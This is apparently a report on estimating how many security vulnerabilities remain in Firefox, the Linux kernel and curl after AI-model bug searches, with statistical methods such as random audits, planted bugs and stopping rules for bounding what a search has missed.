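| Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | 22 | 14 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in April | 271 | 180 |
| GPT-6 Cyber, announced in November | at least 81 | 81 |

The number of fixes per month rose even more steeply. According to Mozilla, Firefox releases fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025, 60 to 70 in each of February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Outside researchers reported 41 of the April bugs. Besides the 271, Mozilla found another 111 itself. Mythos found about a third of these, which were fixed in other releases. The same system running other models found another third, and other methods such as fuzzing found the remaining 37 or so. Those 37 alone outnumber the bugs fixed in a typical month of 2025, so there was no sign in April that the AI searches were using up the bugs that older methods could find.

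Searchers were still finding serious flaws in October. Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026) lists high-impact flaws found by Mozilla staff, several outside researchers and Amy Burnett of OpenAI. At least five of Burnett's were in the JavaScript engine and the closely related WebAssembly code, close to where Anthropic had started its search at the beginning of the year. Either the earlier searches missed them or the code was new. Some of them may be among the 81. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) cites a news report that Mozilla credited OpenAI again in the advisory for Firefox 159.

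### The Linux kernel and curl

The counts for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have not fallen. At the Black Hat security conference in 2026, Yan Shoshitaishvili of Arizona State University described a search he ran with undergraduates. According to the security blog WeLiveSecurity, the team compared its results with the 479 kernel vulnerabilities that the *Washington Post* had attributed to Mythos in June. With older GPT models, the students found about 300. They thought the workflows around Mythos explained the difference, so they built similar ones around three GPT models and found about 600. They then trained the models on the properties of known vulnerabilities and found about 1,000.

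In November, OpenAI reported a much larger search with its own security model. According to *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026), scout agents picked promising parts of the code, and analyst agents flagged suspicious logic in them. Other agents then tried to trigger each suspected bug in a virtual machine, and a last group tried to turn the confirmed bugs into attacks that give an ordinary user full control of the computer. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 for each vulnerability with a working attack, according to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*.

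| Searcher | Number | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| University team, older GPT models | about 300 | vulnerabilities |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 479 | vulnerabilities |
| University team, better workflows | about 600 | vulnerabilities |
| University team, workflows and training | about 1,000 | vulnerabilities |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's system | 166 | vulnerabilities with a working attack |
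| GPT-6 Cyber in OpenAI's system | 1,724 | vulnerabilities reproduced |
| GPT-6 Cyber in OpenAI's system | 948 | vulnerabilities with a working attack |

The university team more than tripled its count without access to a newer generation of models, and ended with about twice as many finds as Mythos. That suggests Mythos was far from finding everything that existing models could find in the kernel. It also means that, for these estimates, the searcher is the whole combination of model, workflow, training and budget.

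The totals don't show how much the lists overlap. If the students' 1,000 finds include most of Mythos's 479, much the same bugs are easy for both searches to find. If they include only a few, many more bugs probably remain. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that people were publicly discussing a third of the flaws in OpenAI's announcement. If those people had found the flaws independently, the overlap is real, but like the 40 percent in the RAND data, it is not enough to estimate the total.

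For smaller projects, the counts may be too low to support any estimate. The data-transfer program curl has far less code than a browser or an operating system. It is among the first participants in OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, in which researchers use OpenAI's models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. If a search of curl confirmed a single vulnerability, the average number confirmed by such searches could be anything from 0.03 to 5.6, with 95 percent confidence. Chao's corrected formula would put the minimum number missed at zero, because f1(f1 − 1) is zero when there is only one singleton.

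### Why the counts do not form a decay curve

The removal method estimates a total from the drop in finds between two equal searches of the same code. It gives impossible and contradictory results for Firefox. The rise from 22 finds to 271 gives an original total of minus two vulnerabilities, while the fall from 271 to 81 gives about 35 remaining. The high-severity finds alone, 180 and 81, give about 66 high-severity vulnerabilities remaining, which is more than the estimate for all severities.

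An invented case shows how much each departure from the ideal matters. Suppose a program has 400 vulnerabilities and a search finds 60 percent of them. Developers fix these 240, which leaves 160. The table gives the result of a second search when one thing changes at a time:

| What changes | Second search reports | Estimated original total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96 | 400 |
| New code adds 60 vulnerabilities | 132 | 533 |
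| Other people find and fix 80 in between | 48 | 300 |
| The second searcher finds 90 percent of what is there | 144 | 600 |
| The second report leaves out the third that are less severe | 64 | 327 |

All of these things changed at once in Firefox. Mozilla released eight major versions between Firefox 150 in April and Firefox 158 in October, which brought in new code. Mozilla's own system and outside researchers also kept finding bugs, so GPT-6 Cyber could no longer find those. These two changes push the estimate in opposite directions, and we can't tell from the counts which had the larger effect.

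The searches also differed in effort and tools. An outside team found Anthropic's 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla's engineers found the 271 by running many agents in parallel, using a system they had refined with the people fixing the bugs. Mozilla says this system had already found an impressive number of vulnerabilities with Opus 4.6, so the increase from 22 to 271 overstates the difference between the two models. The system searched only files and functions that Mozilla had selected, partly by human judgment, and other parts of the browser may have had much less attention.

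Another problem is that organizations apply severity cut-offs differently. Mozilla rates a bug as high severity if it produces certain dangerous kinds of crash, and generally doesn't check whether an attacker could exploit it. OpenAI's figure of 948 for Linux counts only bugs for which its agents built a working attack, so it depends on the model's skill at building attacks as well as finding bugs. These abilities can improve at very different rates, so a count of exploitable bugs can rise sharply even if nobody finds a new one. When Anthropic had Opus 4.6 and Mythos try to exploit the same set of bugs in Firefox's JavaScript engine, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181 working exploits.

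Severity ratings can also change after a bug has been found. According to Bot Mutiny, GPT-6 Cyber showed that 30 known Firefox issues were more severe than people had thought. These 30 include only known issues whose severity the model raised, and exclude everything that Mozilla had already fixed, so comparing them with the 81 new finds would not show how much the model's search overlapped with earlier ones.

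Counting published advisories instead of bugs gives yet another result. A CVE is a public identifier for a vulnerability, and Mozilla used to group the bugs it found itself under a few CVEs. Firefox 150 had three such groups, with 154, 55 and 107 bugs. These 316 bugs therefore added only three CVEs, whereas the 22 vulnerabilities from Opus 4.6 had added 22. By Firefox 158, Mozilla had begun to publish a separate advisory for each bug. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Mozilla expects the rules for numbering CVEs to change, and warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security because companies don't have to assign CVEs to flaws they discover internally. A switch from grouped to separate CVEs would raise the count even if the number of bugs stayed the same.

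Mozilla has also released new versions of Firefox more often since September 2026. If it fixes a steady 100 bugs a month, each release contains 100 fixes on a monthly schedule but only 50 on a fortnightly one. A chart of fixes per release would then fall by half, which could be mistaken for a sign that bugs were running out.

Finally, the number of fixes depends on how many people can check and repair bugs. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort in the spring. Shoshitaishvili's team found kernel bugs faster than it could write proper reports about them. OpenAI had passed 304 critical findings on to Linux developers, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026). Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics*, argue that AI shifts the bottleneck from finding bugs to checking and repairing them and releasing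 the fixes. They calculate the cost of a confirmed vulnerability by dividing the cost of producing and checking all the reports by the number that turn out to be security flaws. Anthropic's 112 reports yielded 22 vulnerabilities, so somebody had to check about five reports for each one. When the people doing this work reach their limit, fixes per month will level off, regardless of how many bugs remain.

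### Finite defects or new layers

Mozilla believes defenders can find nearly all the vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, who rejects the prediction that future models will uncover entirely new forms of vulnerability that we can't currently comprehend. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* reports the economic argument. An attacker can profit from spending months of costly work on a single flaw as long as people can find bugs that machines cannot. If machines can find all of them cheaply, the defender can find them first.

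Researchers had previously escaped Firefox's sandbox, which isolates the code that handles websites, by tampering with certain shared JavaScript objects. Instead of fixing each case separately, Mozilla changed the design so that nobody could alter those objects. The logs of the AI searches contain many attempts at this kind of escape, all of which failed. These failures are stronger evidence than an empty list of finds, because they show that the agents looked in the right place. They show that a design change can remove one kind of bug, but reveal little about how many bugs of other kinds remain.

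Timothée Chauvin, who has analyzed the public evidence on Mythos with Epoch AI, gives a more general reason to expect the bugs to run out. Before AI, attackers and defenders each examined only a small part of the world's code, because skilled people were scarce and even fuzzers took a lot of work to set up. Much of what Mythos found was in code that nobody had searched for vulnerabilities before. Chauvin also argues that severe vulnerabilities are usually easy to spot for someone who reads the right code while looking for them. If so, a model that has read all the code will have found most of the severe vulnerabilities, and a better model will find few more.

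A WeLiveSecurity post likewise suggests that discoveries may soon peak, as AI works through the software written over the past 30 years and developers check new code before releasing it. But it adds that further discoveries would then come from improvements to the models. The dispute is over how many of these there would be.

Aggarwal and Singh, on the other hand, think vulnerabilities are dense. They point out that each AI milestone looked like a limit until the next model passed it. They cite Anthropic's comparison on about 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz that fuzzers had already tested. Opus 4.6 produced about 275 crashes in the two lowest of five severity levels, and Mythos produced 595. Mythos also took complete control of ten fully patched programs, which Opus 4.6 never did. This comparison is better than the one between the models' Firefox results because both models worked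 on the same projects. In a similar comparison by OpenAI on Linux, GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 working attacks and GPT-6 Cyber produced 948 using the same system. But some of that gap must come from skill in building attacks.

The individual bugs in Firefox fit either view. Mythos and the other models found one that was 15 years old and another 20 years old. A third appears only when a web page contains a table with more than 65,535 rows and uses a rare setting. Fuzzers had missed it for years because it was in a layer they had almost no chance of reaching, but a competent reader of the relevant code might have spotted it quickly, as Chauvin's argument implies. These finds show that models reach bugs that fuzzers miss, but they don't show that the next model will find any that are beyond Mythos.

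DARPA, a US defense research agency, ran a contest in which AI systems searched for a known number of planted vulnerabilities. The best systems found 37 percent of them in 2024 and 86 percent a year later. In the second year, the winning systems also found 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, so finding every planted one would not have meant that the programs had no others.

An early test by Anthropic shows that a high success rate on known bugs can mislead. Before searching Firefox for new vulnerabilities, Anthropic had Opus 4.6 look for old ones in past versions, and it found a high percentage of them. If those bugs had been a fair sample of all the bugs in Firefox, the model should have been able to find most of the rest. But Mozilla's system later found hundreds more, most of them with a newer model. Anthropic had already warned that some of the old vulnerabilities might have been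 in the model's training data. Bugs that people have found are also likely to be easier to find than bugs that everybody has missed.

Any given version of Firefox contains a finite number of bugs. The disagreement is about whether Mythos missed only a few of them, or missed many that it is very unlikely to find. As the example of the 10,000 hidden bugs showed, both cases can produce the same record.

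### Did Mythos find 70 to 80 percent?

Chauvin's best guess is that Mythos, earlier models and methods such as fuzzing have together probably found 70 to 80 percent of the severe vulnerabilities in the code they reviewed. Chauvin acknowledges that such numbers are hard to estimate, but concludes that no future model will find as many old vulnerabilities as Mythos did.

If the 271 vulnerabilities Mythos found in Firefox were 80 percent of the total, 68 would remain, and if they were 70 percent, 116 would remain. The 81 that GPT-6 Cyber found fall between these figures, but this does not confirm the estimate, because GPT-6 Cyber may have found only some of those left. If it found half, 162 were left and Mythos had found about 63 percent of the total. Later finds can show that Mythos's share was below 70 percent, but not that it was at least 70 percent, because more vulnerabilities may still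 be undiscovered.

Nor do the 81 refute the estimate, because the number they should be compared with depends on what counts as already found. Chauvin's estimate covers only severe vulnerabilities, whereas 91 of the 271 were of moderate or low severity. It also includes finds by earlier methods. Anthropic's remark that 14 is almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities fixed in 2025 implies that there were about 75 that year. The table assumes the same number for each of the four years before:

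| Vulnerabilities counted as already found | Number | Left if this is 80% | Left if this is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Mythos finds in Firefox 150 | 271 | 68 | 116 |
| High-severity Mythos finds only | 180 | 45 | 77 |
| High-severity finds by Mythos, by Opus 4.6 and over the five years to 2025 | 569 | 142 | 244 |

The 81 further finds are slightly more than the estimate in the second row allows, but well within the estimate in the third.

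A fair test of the estimate would count only severe vulnerabilities that already existed in April, because Mythos could not have found one that Mozilla introduced in August. It would include those that other searchers found between April and November, which are not among the 81. The test would therefore need the age of every severe vulnerability that anybody found after April.

The estimate may also be too high for Firefox. Chauvin makes exceptions to the rule that severe vulnerabilities are easy to spot, mainly for use-after-free bugs, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, and race conditions, in which the result depends on the timing of events. Both are common in Firefox. At least five of the 12 examples Mozilla published from its AI searches are of these kinds, as are many of the high-impact flaws fixed in Firefox 158. So Mythos could have found 80 percent of the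 severe vulnerabilities in most projects but a much lower share in Firefox.

The Linux counts are harder to reconcile with the estimate. GPT-6 Cyber found 948 vulnerabilities that give an ordinary user full control, about twice as many as the 479 of all kinds attributed to Mythos. If all 948 were old and had escaped earlier searches, Mythos and earlier methods would need to have found about 2,200 to 3,800 severe vulnerabilities in the kernel for the 948 to be the missing 20 to 30 percent. If other people had already found a third of the 948, the range would be about 1,500 to 2,500. Decades of earlier work on Linux might account for that many.

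But then Chauvin's conclusion about future models would not follow for the kernel. Suppose Mythos found M severe vulnerabilities and earlier methods found E. If these together make up 70 percent of the total, 3/7 of (M + E) remain, which is less than M only when E is less than about 1.3 times M. In a program that people had hardly examined before, E is close to zero and the conclusion holds. In the kernel, E may be several times M, so a later model could find more than Mythos did even if the 70 percent estimate is right. The estimate also covers only code that Mythos reviewed. If that was only part of the kernel, many of the 948 could be in the rest.

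## Search designs that give a valid bound

The published counts don't show whether Mythos found 70 to 80 percent of the severe vulnerabilities, because they all come from searches in which the models and their operators chose where to look. A developer who plans ahead can get better evidence by randomly choosing some of the places to search.

### Auditing the unexamined part

Suppose an agent has searched a large program and left 26,000 files unexamined. The developer picks 300 of them at random, checks each one thoroughly and finds nothing wrong. If more than 1 percent of the unexamined files were faulty, a random 300 would include at least one faulty file more than 95 percent of the time. The developer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that at most about 1 percent of the 26,000, or 260 files, are faulty. This is the same calculation as the 3/n rule, but here the files are picked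 at random, so the limit holds however the agent chose the files it examined and however often its policy changed. If one of the 300 had been faulty, the limit would have been about 410 files.

The agent's own record cannot replace the audit. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this by comparing the program with a second one that is identical in every part the agent examined but faulty in every part it did not. The agent would produce the same record for both programs, so a limit that relies only on the record and holds for every program must allow for all 26,000 files being faulty.

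They also prove that any valid audit that can rule out m faulty files among N unexamined ones must check a number of files roughly proportional to N/m. In the example, ruling out 26 or more faulty files would take about 2,800 checks that find no faulty file, and ruling out even one would take 24,700. Audits are therefore a good way to show that a search has not missed a great deal, but they need very many checks to show that it has missed almost nothing.

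Whether a limit of 260 missed files is reassuring depends on how many faulty files the search found. If the agent found 1,000, it found at least 79 percent of the total, but if it found 50, it may have found as little as 16 percent.

All this assumes that the check catches every faulty file in the sample. If it catches only half of them, the limit doubles to about 520. The checker may be unable to detect some bugs, and the audit gives no limit on those. If the same agent does the checking, the audit limits only what that agent would find in the other files, and a better successor might find more. But a developer who could not afford expert reviewers for 26,000 files may be able to afford them for 300. The experts should also check a sample of the files that the agent passed as clean, since it may have missed bugs there.

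Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari add that the search must be fixed before anyone looks at the audit results. If the developer uses those results to redirect the agent, the next audit needs a new sample.

### When to stop reading

Researchers who write systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question, regularly have to make this kind of decision. A database search may return thousands of abstracts, only a few percent of them relevant. A machine-learning model ranks the abstracts, the researchers read the most promising ones, and the model retrains on their decisions. The researchers can't know their recall, the share of relevant abstracts found so far, for certain until they have read everything.

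Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, proposed a rule for stopping with 95 percent confidence that recall is at least 95 percent:

1. Read documents in the model's order for a while, then switch to reading the remaining ones in random order.
2. After each document, calculate the smallest number of relevant documents that must have been left at the switch if recall is still below 95 percent.
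3. Calculate the chance that a random sample from a pile with that many relevant documents would contain as few as the readers have found since the switch. Stop if this chance is below 5 percent.

One test collection had 47 relevant documents among 5,999. When the readers had found 45 of them, 5,029 documents remained unread, and recall could be below 95 percent only if at least three of those were relevant. To rule that out, the readers would have to read about 3,200 of the remaining documents, chosen at random, and find none relevant. In another collection, they had to rule out 13 relevant documents among 3,369, which would take only about 690.

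Callaghan and Müller-Hansen simulated 100 reviews on each of 21 collections from completed reviews and compared several rules:

| Stopping rule | Simulated reviews that missed 95% recall | Average reading saved |
|---|---|---|
| Test on a random sample of the remainder | 3.3% | 15% |
| Same test on the documents the model ranked highest | 0.95% | 17% |
| Stop after 50 irrelevant documents in a row | 39% | 41% |
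| Estimate the total from a random sample at the start | 40% | most often none |

The last rule fails because it is sensitive to small errors in the estimated total. If 500 of 20,000 documents are relevant and the readers start with a random 1,000, they will stop too early 48 percent of the time. Another 29 percent of the time, they will overestimate the total so much that they never reach their target and read every document.

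The second rule in the table did best, but it treats the model's latest picks as a random sample. This is safe only if those picks are at least as likely to be relevant as the documents left over. That seems to have been true of these collections, but it would be false for the agent that spent 1,000 sessions on a bug-free file parser before turning to the network code. A random sample is safer for a learned policy. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen did not formally correct for testing again after every document, though the error rate stayed below 5 percent in their simulations.

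In *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (2024), Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues later argued that a stopping rule should state both a target recall and a level of confidence. They also rejected rules with settings that nobody can choose well without knowing the result, such as how many irrelevant documents in a row should end the screening. At the time, the handbook of Cochrane, a leading publisher of medical reviews, did not recommend stopping early. Many reviewers stop early anyway, often without explaining how they decided when to stop. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* (2025) examined 96 reviews that had excluded studies automatically, and 57 of them did not give their stopping rule.

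In *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024) have an ensemble of models choose the documents and use Chao's estimator to decide when to stop. This method did well in simulations on several collections, but Chao's estimator gives only a minimum for the number of relevant documents missed. In *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, Fletcher and Stevenson (2026) stop when the documents already read contain enough information to settle the review's conclusion. That can make sense in medicine, where one more study often changes little, but it is less useful for security, because an attacker may need only one vulnerability.

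### Planting known bugs

Unlike an audit, planting bugs doesn't require a list of everything the search could have examined or a reliable way to check each item. Suppose a developer plants 100 bugs in a program, and the agent finds 86 of them along with 43 real ones. If real bugs are as easy to find as planted ones, the 43 are about 86 percent of all the real bugs, so there are about 50 in total and about seven remain. This is the Lincoln–Petersen formula, with planted bugs in place of banded frogs. Allowing for chance, about 2 to 15 real bugs could remain.

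The assumption that real and planted bugs are equally hard to find affects the estimate far more than chance does. If the agent is only half as likely to find a real bug as a planted one, there are 100 real bugs and 57 remain undiscovered.

The largest public test with planted bugs is DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, in which the share found rose from 37 percent in 2024 to 86 percent in 2025. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the 2025 figure is 54 out of 63 vulnerabilities, counting those found by at least one of the seven finalists' systems. DARPA had originally announced 70 planted vulnerabilities, which would have made the share 77 percent.

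Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, later counted 25 real vulnerabilities among the systems' finds, where DARPA had counted 18. If the systems had found 86 percent of the real ones too, only about four would have remained undiscovered in all the contest's projects. That is hard to believe, because the security company AISLE says its tool has found 35 in curl alone, though some of those may be in code the contest did not test.

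The planted vulnerabilities were probably much easier to find. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on them for up to six hours per test program, and it triggered 34 of the 63. The organizers deliberately put easy ones in several projects to test whether the systems could repair them. In addition, 30 of the 63 (including some that the fuzzer triggered) were in recent code changes that the organizers pointed out to the systems, a hint that isn't available when searching for a 15-year-old browser bug.

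In *AIxCC curl details* (2025), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes vulnerabilities planted in curl for the AIxCC competition. Three were nearly identical flaws in support for made-up protocols, including one protocol called "totallyfineprotocl". Another flaw copied a header of any length into a 64-byte buffer. Stenberg suspected that many current tools could find them. The organizers could have put old, real bugs back into the code instead, but those may also be unusually easy for a model to find, as in Anthropic's early Firefox test.

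If planted bugs are easier to find than real ones, the share of them found will be higher than the share of real bugs found, so the estimate of what remains is only a minimum. A low share is therefore more informative than a high one. An agent that misses half of the crude planted bugs has probably missed at least half of the real ones. Planted bugs can also reveal that a search has failed. In the final, compiling the network analyzer Wireshark took about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed two of the systems. A crashed system reports no bugs, so without planted ones, its lack of reports could be mistaken for evidence that the code was clean.

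### Keeping part of the search random

The US tax agency, the IRS, has long separated searching from estimating. It audits about 15,000 tax returns a year at random and directs other audits at returns that look suspicious. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) explains that the IRS uses only the random audits to estimate how much income tax individuals underreport.

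A developer could similarly reserve 100 of an agent's 1,000 sessions. In each reserved session, a fixed version of the agent examines a randomly chosen file with fixed instructions. The other 900 sessions follow the learned policy, which must not use the results of the reserved ones. The reserved sessions all come from the same distribution, so the classical estimators apply to them without adaptive bias. If no reserved session finds a bug that the other 900 missed, another session of the same kind has at most about a 3 percent chance of finding one.

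Choosing files at random is better than generating random bytes. Random bytes would almost never pass a program's check for a magic number (the fixed bytes that identify a file format), so a low upper bound on what they could find would be valid but nearly useless.

The drawback of random sessions is that they find less. *Improving Vulnerability Inspection Efficiency Using Active Learning* (Yu, Theisen and colleagues, 2018) gives figures for estimating how much less. The researchers simulated a reviewer reading the 28,750 C and C++ files of Firefox, 271 of which had known vulnerabilities. (The match with Mythos's count of 271 vulnerabilities is a coincidence.) The reviewer had to read 94 percent of the files in random order to find 95 percent of the vulnerable ones, but only 20 percent, or 5,750 files, when a trained model chose which to read.

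The table estimates, from their results, what happens if the reviewer gives a tenth of the reading to random files:

| Total files read | Vulnerable files found, all chosen by the model | Lost by making a tenth random |
|---|---|---|
| 2,012 | 190 | about 9 |
| 5,750 | 257 | about 4 |

The loss is smaller in the longer search because the last files the model picks are rarely vulnerable. But the guarantee is also modest. The reviewer there would read 575 random files from those the model had not chosen, and would most likely find no vulnerable ones. That would give an upper bound of about 120 vulnerable files still unread, when the true number was about 18. The reviewer could claim to have found at least 67 percent of the vulnerable files, although the real share was 93 percent.

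The policy's choices can also count toward the estimate if the developer records the policy's probability of selecting each file. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator divides each find by that probability and adds the results. Suppose an agent picks each of 100 parser files with a probability of 50 percent and each of 10,000 other files with a probability of 1 percent. It finds ten faulty parser files and one faulty file elsewhere. The estimated total is 10/0.5 + 1/0.01 = 120 faulty files, of which 109 remain unfound.

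The estimate is right on average, even if the policy changes between rounds, as long as every file has some chance of selection in each round and somebody records that chance. But it can vary widely by chance. The estimated total would have been 20 with no finds outside the parser and 220 with two. Raising the smallest probabilities makes the estimate steadier but sends the agent to more unpromising files.

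Henderson and colleagues tested this trade-off on IRS data from 2006 to 2014, treating the random audits as the whole population of taxpayers. Their method sorts returns into groups by predicted underreporting, samples more often from the groups with higher predictions, and picks at random within each group. It recovered about as much money as the alternatives and gave an unbiased but more variable estimate of underreporting. Always auditing the returns with the highest predictions, and using the model to estimate the rest, recovered plenty of money but gave a substantially biased estimate. Adding a small share of random audits removed much of the bias but wasn't guaranteed to remove all of it.

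A language-model agent that decides which file to open leaves no record of each file's probability of being chosen. One solution is to have the agent rate the files and a separate program pick among them at random, with probabilities based on the ratings and a minimum probability for every file.

### Letting the model estimate what it missed

Yu and colleagues' tool, HARMLESS, estimates the number of undiscovered vulnerable files without a random sample. After every 100 files, it retrains a simple classifier on the words in the code and the reviewer's verdicts. At first it picks files whose classification is uncertain, and once the reviewer has found ten vulnerable files, it picks those most likely to be vulnerable. To estimate how many are left, it converts the classifier's scores for the unread files into probabilities, provisionally labels some of these files as vulnerable, refits the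 probabilities, and repeats this until the estimated total stops changing. The reviewer stops when the number found reaches a chosen share of that total.

Yu and colleagues also tried a version that used records of which files had been involved in crashes, and that started with the files that crashed most. These are the median results of 30 simulations for all types of vulnerability together:

| Target | Found, using code only | Files read | Found, using code and crashes | Files read |
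|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 15% | 67% | 8% |
| 95% | 95% | 21% | 70% | 8% |
| 99% | 99% | 43% | 99% | 46% |

The version that used only the code was very accurate, although for one type of vulnerability it stopped at 91 percent when aiming for 95. With the crash records, the tool found vulnerable files slightly faster but stopped far too early, because it estimated that there were about 200 in total when there were 271. Starting with crash-prone files may have skewed the classifier's predictions for the others. Repeating the search would not have exposed the error, since the results of the middle half of the 30 simulations fell within two percentage points of each other.

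The estimate also depends on the reviewer. Yu and colleagues cite evidence that people miss 47 percent of defects on average when they inspect code. When the simulated reviewer missed half of the vulnerable files, the typical share found fell from 96 to 48 percent, but the tool stopped after about the same amount of reading. The share rose to about 71 percent when a second person rechecked the half of the files that the classifier scored as most suspicious.

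Even the accurate results concern only vulnerabilities that people had found by November 2017. The simulation treated every file without one of these vulnerabilities as clean, but some of the Firefox bugs that AI models found in 2026 were 15 or 20 years old.

When the version with crash records stopped at 70 percent, it left about 26,000 files unread, 81 of them with known vulnerabilities. A random audit of 300 of those files would have had about a 60 percent chance of including at least one of the 81. Even if the sample had included none, the developer would have learned only that at most about 260 vulnerable files remained. Since the search had found 190, that bound would not have supported the tool's estimate that it had found 95 percent.
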